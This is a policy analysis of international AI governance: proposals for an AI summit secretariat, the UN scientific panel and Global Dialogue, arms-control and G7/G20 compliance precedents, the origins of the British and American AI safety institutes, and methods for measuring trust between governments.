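Track 1, the core group, would handle the risks and rules of the most capable models. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation. The leading companies could attend as observers. Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members, including the United States, China, India, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Africa or Latin America. Including China would be a change from the second day at Bletchley, when Britain limited the discussion of testing to allies. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI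 could serve the public.

Track 1 members would set the terms of membership, but the plan leaves open who would choose the first ones. Finding an organization to host the staff is also difficult. The OECD, for example, already supports other AI work, but China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues therefore prefer to begin with a small team and expand it if governments find it useful. They also acknowledge that a good design cannot replace political will, and that rigid rules could drive away the leaders whose interest made the early summits work.

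An earlier proposal for the AI summit series called for governments to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months. An update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that the series had hosts lined up through 2028 but still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. It again recommended two tracks. Lining up hosts was easier because letting a volunteer host costs the other governments nothing, while a secretariat needs their money and takes some control away from each host.

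American policy is a larger obstacle. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance "must be local" and warned against bureaucracies and centralised control. A standing committee on frontier AI sounds much like what he rejected. The United States might accept regular technical meetings under a modest name, as it did when the network of AI safety institutes became a network for measurement.

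### The case for opening the summits

Hickok and colleagues also want a secretariat and better follow-up, but they would widen the group that shapes decisions. India set up working groups and put sessions run by civil society organisations on the official programme. Their own side event drew more than 400 people. Yet civil society groups could not attend on the day Narendra Modi spoke to visiting leaders and executives. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite outsiders to speak on panels but don't let them help shape the agenda or the final text.

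One argument for openness is fairness to the people who will live with the technology, most of whom are in countries with no leading AI developer. A more practical argument is that outside groups have done much of the checking on whether companies kept their promises, while governments have shown little interest in doing so.

Larger meetings tend to produce weaker texts mostly because they include more governments. The UN's consultations before its July meeting suggest that other participants might have the opposite effect. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. People who choose to answer a UN consultation aren't a representative sample, so the result needs some caution, but it gives Track 1 a reason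 to admit independent researchers as well as companies.

### Who keeps the list of promises

After the February 2025 deadline for the Seoul company pledges, a civil society tracker found that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Trackers like this can embarrass companies, but they depend on volunteers and donors staying interested.

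After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, offered to track past and future summit commitments more regularly. In *Building Momentum*, it also promises to hold regular calls that would produce recommendations for the Swiss hosts. Its links to companies could help it get answers from them, but they also give outsiders a reason to check its judgements.

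Any tracker will find it easier to assess the companies' pledges than the vaguer resolutions of governments.

### What the United Nations created

The UN has fixed some of these problems, at least on paper. In August 2025 its members created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives both a written mandate that excludes military AI.

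The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and others exchange views, and two co-chairs write a summary. The second pair of co-chairs has the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These would feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. A draft from the United Nations (2025) had gone further, with plans for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review. The resolution would not have been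 binding, but governments would have had to vote on it or openly accept it.

The Dialogue may also prove temporary. The members guaranteed only two sessions, and they may decide whether to continue during the digital policy review, at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Dialogue's staff come from four UN offices (United Nations, 2026), including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and the Assembly gave them no new budget.

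### The first Dialogue

The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Many of those countries have never been invited to help draft an AI summit text.

The panel, which Bengio chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report. According to Tanner and colleagues, it put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. The countries that sent the other 161 delegations therefore hold at most about a tenth of that computing power between them. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they wanted to keep politics out of the evidence.

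The Dialogue's own co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
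- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these assigns anyone a task, so no government could break them. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces the difficulty to the UN's universal membership, which gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The New York University centre's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a negotiated roadmap with annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Dialogue could discuss such a document but has no authority to adopt it.

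### American and Chinese positions at the UN

The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach", Newsday reported. The United States still sent a White House adviser to Geneva in July, where the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. Attending at that level let Washington hear the discussion without endorsing it.

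China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (闫, 2026) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, also said countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. That principle appeals to many developing countries, and it suits China, whose companies want to sell to them despite American objections. In September, a Chinese spokesman defended the new bilateral talks with Washington while repeating that the UN should lead, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

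As with the Paris statement, the American refusal is more informative than China's support, because Beijing gives up very little by offering it. But the vote reflects the administration's view of the UN, and Trump agreed to direct talks with China seven months later. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN could produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

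### Private complaints between Washington and Moscow

None of these AI forums has a place to raise a suspected breach. The United States and the Soviet Union created one under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Their Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner and staff on each side. Either government could ask about apparent violations, and the proceedings stayed private unless both agreed to publish them.

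The commission handled several disputes well in its early years. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles, which could have been a forbidden test of missile defence. The Americans raised it in early 1975 and the activity soon stopped, although the Soviet Union never admitted a breach. Soviet officials complained that the shelters American crews had put over missile silos during building work blocked the view from satellites. The Americans later made the shelters much smaller.

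In 1976 the Soviets missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and admitted it before the Americans brought it up. They promised to complete the work by June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement missile submarines begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished, and they kept both promises.

Privacy helped because a government could correct its conduct without admitting fault. It also removed the public embarrassment that discourages governments from breaking other pledges. The commission could work without that embarrassment because each side could check by satellite whether the other had stopped.

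A deliberate violation was much harder to settle. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed early-warning radars. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space. Ronald Reagan's government publicly accused Moscow of a violation in 1984, and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, compared the commission to an Orwellian memory hole. Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and agreed to dismantle the radar. Neither private talks nor five years of public accusations had stopped the project, and the change of leadership probably mattered more than either.

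The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could grow into a similar body for AI. But the commission's officials had a detailed treaty to argue about, while American and Chinese officials have not agreed on any limit on AI models that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with more than 120 members. This gives them much that the AI summits lack, including regular meetings and UN staff. They have still produced little, mainly because they make decisions by consensus.

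Members first discussed these weapons in 2014, and a formal group of experts took up the subject in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. Many governments wanted a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, and in 2021 a review conference could not agree to start negotiations. The United States, Russia and India were among those opposed. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia held up the adoption of an agenda, so delegates met informally.

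In 2023 members asked the experts to draft elements of "an instrument" and to report to the next review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. At that conference a single objection was again enough to block treaty negotiations.

Under the consensus rule, a larger group is less likely to pass a proposal. If each of 125 governments has an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal passes 28% of the time. Among 16 governments, the size of the proposed Track 1, it passes 85% of the time. But objections mostly come from the powers with the most to lose. If two of the 16 each have a 50% chance of objecting and the other 14 still have a 1% chance, the chance of passing falls to about 22%. A core group on frontier AI would remove many minor vetoes but keep those of the United States and China.

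Governments that lose patience with consensus can go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons and three opposed it. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar text. Governments can also negotiate a treaty among willing countries, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European neighbours of Russia have recently left it. The consensus rule at least ensures that the countries with the weapons have accepted any agreement reached.

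### Plans for 2027

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the second Dialogue for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Geneva summit follows seven weeks later. South Korea hosted the summit that produced the company pledges, so at least one co-chair comes from a government with experience of both processes.

The Swiss government published a broad outline for its summit in August, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, describes a motion from all the parliamentary groups that calls for greater ambition and matching funding. The government was hesitant at first but has recommended accepting the motion.

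Andrey wants the summit to lay an international foundation for handling extreme risks and to support standards and independent testing. He suggests turning a Swiss cybersecurity testing institute into a laboratory whose AI findings other countries would accept. These are his own ideas, not government policy. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) similarly argues that Geneva should set up processes that can sustain cooperation beyond a single summit cycle.

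Andrey's model for Geneva is Basel, where banking supervisors have met since the 1970s. The Basel Committee is a useful example because it is informal but permanent. Its standards have no legal force unless national authorities choose to write them into law, but it has a small permanent staff and publishes reports on which members have done so. Both the United States and China belong. The committee was also slow, taking about 14 years to produce its first agreement on how much capital banks should hold.

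### Speed or follow-up

Suppose a process produces v new commitments a year and keeps a share r of the old ones alive from one year to the next. In the long run the number in force approaches

v / (1 − r).

In an invented example, an informal series of meetings might produce one agreement a year and keep half of its agreements from each year to the next, so the number in force levels off at about two. A permanent body might produce half as many, because more governments have to agree, but keep 90% of them each year, so its total levels off at about five. The informal series stays ahead for the first four years and falls behind in the fifth. The example shows how the early AI summits could look more productive than the UN and still produce fewer lasting agreements.

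The result changes if the technology makes commitments obsolete. If a third of them become useless every year regardless of who maintains them, the informal series ends up with 1.5 useful commitments and the permanent body with 1.25. A permanent body is therefore most valuable for arrangements that age slowly, such as contact lists, testing methods and complaint procedures. A threshold based on this year's models needs to be changed quickly, which is difficult for a body that works by consensus among 190 governments.

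A public record of promises would barely slow the summits. Switzerland could publish a list of what each government and company has promised since Bletchley, ask each for a written reply before June, and pass the file to the United Arab Emirates for 2028. It would not need anyone's consent. A forum for complaints would take much longer to create, since governments would first have to agree on a rule specific enough to show when someone had broken it.

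## Separating the effect of a conference from what would have happened anyway

To tell which promises governments kept because of a conference, one has to estimate what the same governments would have done if they had never met. Even a complete record of promises would not show this, but dates, budgets and comparisons with other countries can rule out some answers.

### How a conference can seem to work when it does not

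Governments often promise what they already plan to do. Officials who need something for their minister to announce will look first at projects that already have money and approval. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a summit had much effect. Suppose governments keep 80% of the promises they make at a summit. The summit accounts for 10 percentage points of that if they would have done 70% of what they promised anyway, and for 60 points if they would have done only 20%.

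Governments also meet because relations are improving, and the improvement may produce cooperation that looks like a result of the meeting. Reagan held no summit with the three Soviet leaders before Gorbachev, and the change of leader that made the Geneva meeting possible would probably have improved relations even without the meeting. A meeting's effect can also be underestimated. Druckman and Wallensteen found that conflicts prompted superpower summits, and a meeting held when relations are bad may look useless because more trouble follows.

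The timing of announcements can also mislead, because a minister may delay announcing a new policy until a summit brings international reporters to town. A cluster of announcements around a summit is therefore weak evidence of the summit's effect unless the work behind them also started sooner than it otherwise would have. A summit can even delay a policy if a government holds back a finished plan for months to have something to present.

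### High compliance and easy promises

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that governments generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, weak administration or unexpected economic and social change rather than bad faith. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but disputed the inference that enforcement matters little.

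Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance is weak evidence that a treaty changed what they did. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?", a 1996 paper by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds few wrong notes at concerts there or in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments may choose treaties that are easy to keep. The paper therefore emphasizes a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

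Downs and his co-authors expected deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Cheating is punished by suspending the deal. Two periods of suspension are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

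Some of Downs and colleagues' best evidence comes from arms control. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Both governments could comply without changing their plans much. The Washington naval treaty required far more and had far more violations. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* was a fifth heavier than announced. Downs and colleagues also list the *Yamato*, which is a poor example because Japan began building it after its treaty obligations had ended. Despite its worse record of compliance, the naval treaty changed what governments built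 much more than the 1972 agreement did.

The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure a treaty's depth without knowing what governments would have done otherwise. Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating this from conditions at the time of signing or from the earlier trend, but either can fail when politics changes quickly. The INF and START treaties seem to be a counterexample to their argument, because they brought deep cuts without provisions for punishing violations. Downs and his co-authors reply that the Soviet system needed for the comparison had ceased to exist. This is a better answer for START, signed in the Soviet Union's last months, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before it dissolved.

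### Whether treaties constrain governments or select them

Comparing countries that signed a treaty with countries that did not has a similar flaw, because countries that already favour a treaty's aims are more likely to sign. For example, a treaty with no effect might be open to 100 countries. Half are keen on its aims and behave as it requires 90% of the time, while the other half are reluctant and do so 30% of the time. If 40 keen countries and five reluctant ones sign, the signers will meet its requirements 83% of the time and the rest 41%. The treaty would seem to improve behaviour by 42 percentage points.

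Two papers published together in 2005 disagreed about how much Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement had changed governments' behavior, and how much would have happened anyway. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict current payments abroad, for instance by stopping companies from buying foreign currency to pay for imports. It can't formally withdraw, and the IMF does not directly reward countries that accept or punish those that don't. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

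Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined her data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Much of the change came before signing. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before a country accepted the article. This fits the IMF's usual practice of urging governments to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Von Stein then estimated the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, allowing for unmeasured influences on both, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In these estimates, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

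Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can be signed mainly by governments already willing to comply and still constrain them when conditions get harder. They also found that one of von Stein's variables marked the years after signing, so it predicted signing perfectly, and under those conditions her method has no correct estimate. When they reran her model on the assumption that there was no hidden selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between the two results therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

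Simmons and Hopkins paired between 42 and 47 countries that signed with similar countries that did not, matching each pair on its record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The margin of error runs from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be small or large. Pairing also cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. The treaty probably both changed countries' behavior and attracted countries that would have avoided restrictions anyway, but the proportion can't be determined from this evidence.

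A treaty can build trust even if it only selects countries that would have complied anyway. Von Stein suggests that qualifying for the IMF's Article VIII took enough effort to keep out governments that did not intend to comply. If so, acceptance was a costly signal of the kind in Kydd's model, and investors could use it to judge which governments to believe, even if it changed no government's behaviour afterwards. The AI summit declarations have had no such entry requirement.

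### Scoring the promises of the G7 and G20

The G7 and G20 summits are more like the AI summits than treaties are, because leaders make political promises that no court can enforce. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored G7 promises every year since 1996. They give each member +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then convert the average to a percentage, so that an average of 0 becomes 50%.

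The latest results, in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), cover 20 commitments that the researchers chose from the 148 leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. Members scored an average of 80% for compliance, down from between 90 and 96% for the previous four summits. They fully complied in 106 of 160 cases (66%), partly complied in 45 and failed in nine, so the 80% score is not the share of promises they kept.

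Some of the promises were easy to keep. Members scored 100% for continuing to work with developing countries on infrastructure, and 81% for reiterating their commitment to peace in the Middle East. Their lowest score, 31%, was for developing a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, a promise outsiders can check by looking for the document. The two promises specifically about AI, on its use by small businesses and in energy systems, both scored 88%, but neither dealt with dangerous models.

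The scoring rules make the problem of easy promises worse. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a promise to continue past behaviour can count as a commitment because it limits a government's freedom to change course. That is reasonable, but it lets a government earn full marks without doing anything new.

Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* analysed 5,407 compliance scores for 277 promises the G20 made between 2008 and 2018. Average compliance was 71%, and members ranged from 56% for Saudi Arabia to 85% for the European Union and Britain. After allowing for the year and the size of each economy, the study found that several features of a promise were associated with higher or lower scores.

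| Feature | Difference in compliance |
|---|---|
| Firm wording, such as "pledge" rather than "support" | About 12% higher |
| A meeting of ministers on the same subject | About 4% higher |
| A reference to developing countries | About 10% lower |
| A specific date | About 15% lower |

A dated promise may change behaviour more than an undated one and still score lower, as with the naval treaty, so the last result may not contradict the case for deadlines. Kirton and Rapson think a date makes a promise harder to keep. A date also makes failure easier to see, because a promise without one can't be late.

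They recommend firm wording and more ministers' meetings, but warn that these may not be what raises compliance. Leaders may use words like "pledge" only for what they already intend to do. All the features they studied explain only about 7% of the variation in compliance scores, so other factors account for most of it. Comparing members with similar countries outside the group would be a stronger test. If Norway and Switzerland had adopted the same policies on quantum technology as the G7 over the same year, the summit would deserve little credit for the members' policies.

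### How the first AI safety institutes began

The British and American AI safety institutes are the results most often credited to the Bletchley summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, is the source for much of the sequence of events below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | A House of Lords committee proposes a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019 |
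| Spring 2023 | Britain calls new rules for general-purpose models premature, and sets up a £100 million taskforce to develop British AI and encourage its use |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tell Rishi Sunak that Britain could lead a summit |
| June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit; the taskforce turns towards safety under a new chair, the investor Ian Hogarth |
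| July 2023 | The White House says it is developing an executive order on AI |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October 2023 | Joe Biden signs the executive order |
| 1 November 2023 | The summit opens; Kamala Harris, in London, announces an American AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | Britain formally launches its institute |
| February–March 2024 | The American institute gets a director, then a budget of $10 million |

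Britain had already given its institute a leader, a large budget and a safety mission before delegates reached Bletchley, so the two days of talks did not create it, though preparing for the summit may have helped to. Sunak announced the summit and changed the taskforce's purpose in the same month, shortly after meeting the company heads. He may have changed the taskforce so that Britain had something to show its guests, or concern about AI may have led him to make both decisions. The summit probably did more to turn the temporary taskforce into a lasting institution. It also gave the institute a basis for testing companies' models, because the participants on the second day agreed to government testing.

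Biden's executive order on AI was well under way before the Bletchley summit. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as frontier AI, and officials could not have written all that for a two-day meeting about safety. The summit may explain why he signed it that week. The order gave testing work to NIST, the American standards agency, but did not create an institute. Six days after Sunak announced a British institute, Harris announced one with the same name inside NIST. The American institute then went three months without a director and four without its own budget, which suggests that the summit set the date of the announcement. Without Bletchley, NIST would probably have done similar work some months later, perhaps under another name. This conclusion would be considerably weaker if it turned out that American officials had planned an institute before June 2023, when Sunak announced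 the summit.

Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had followed with their own AI safety institutes by the end of 2024. All four had attended Bletchley, but so had many countries that did not found one. Britain had also invited governments that were already interested in AI, which creates the same selection problem as in the treaty debate. The four countries may have been copying Britain and the United States, in which case the summit deserves some indirect credit, or they may have been responding to ChatGPT, as Sunak was.

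### What survived changes of government

Both institutes continued after the leaders who founded them left office. Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, kept the British institute but renamed it. As further signs of continuity, Ritchie and colleagues note that Starmer's ministers asked Matt Clifford, who had led preparations for Bletchley, to write a plan for using AI, and that the plan supported the institute's testing. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

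Donald Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the American institute, giving it a new name and a different brief. Officials in two very different administrations evidently found it useful to have government staff who could test advanced models. The purpose Harris announced in London proved less durable. A summit may therefore have more influence on whether an organisation gets started than on what later governments use it for.

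### How researchers could measure trust

A new institute is evidence that a government has changed its policy, but not that it trusts its rivals more. Von Stein gives trust as an example of a factor that researchers cannot observe directly but that may affect both whether governments sign an agreement and whether they comply with it. If governments that trust each other are more likely to sign and comply, trust may be a cause of successful agreements rather than a result.

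One source of evidence is the private assessments in which diplomats and intelligence officers record what they expect other governments to do, often more frankly than ministers speak in public. A researcher could collect such passages from before and after a summit, remove the dates, and have several readers rate how far each writer expected the other side to return cooperation. Some assessments may still be slanted, since an official who wants a deal has reason to describe the rival kindly. Access is a larger obstacle. Britain normally transfers government papers to its National Archives after 20 years, so most records of the Bletchley summit will stay closed until about 2043.

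Surveying officials would be faster. Before the summit and again some months later, researchers could ask attendees in confidence how likely they think it is that a named government would hold back a dangerous model if their own did the same. They would also need to ask colleagues who stayed at home. If the average answer rose from 30 to 38% among attendees and from 31 to 35% among the others, the summit's estimated effect would be four percentage points rather than eight, because something else raised both groups' answers by about four. Ministries usually choose who goes, and may send officials who are already more optimistic. If a ministry had more suitable people than seats, it could fill some seats by lottery, which would make the comparison much fairer. Polls of the general public are easier to run but don't measure how much officials trust other governments.

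The risks a government accepts can also help outsiders estimate its trust. In the example from the opening section, holding back made sense with at least 50% trust if there was good inspection, and at least 80% if there was not. If a government accepts the inspected deal but refuses the uninspected one, its trust is between 50% and 80%. If it later accepts the uninspected deal, its trust has probably passed 80%. This method works only if the gains and losses have stayed the same, and outsiders rarely know them well enough to be sure.

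Almost no study of the AI summits has tried any of this. Researchers have mostly counted signatures, safety frameworks and kept pledges, which are public and quick to check. The relevant officials are few and easy to identify, but they are under orders not to discuss what they think of other governments. Nobody is known to have surveyed them before Bletchley, and no later study can recover what they believed then. Researchers still have time to survey officials before the Geneva summit in June 2027, although American and Chinese officials, whose answers would matter most, are probably the least likely to respond.
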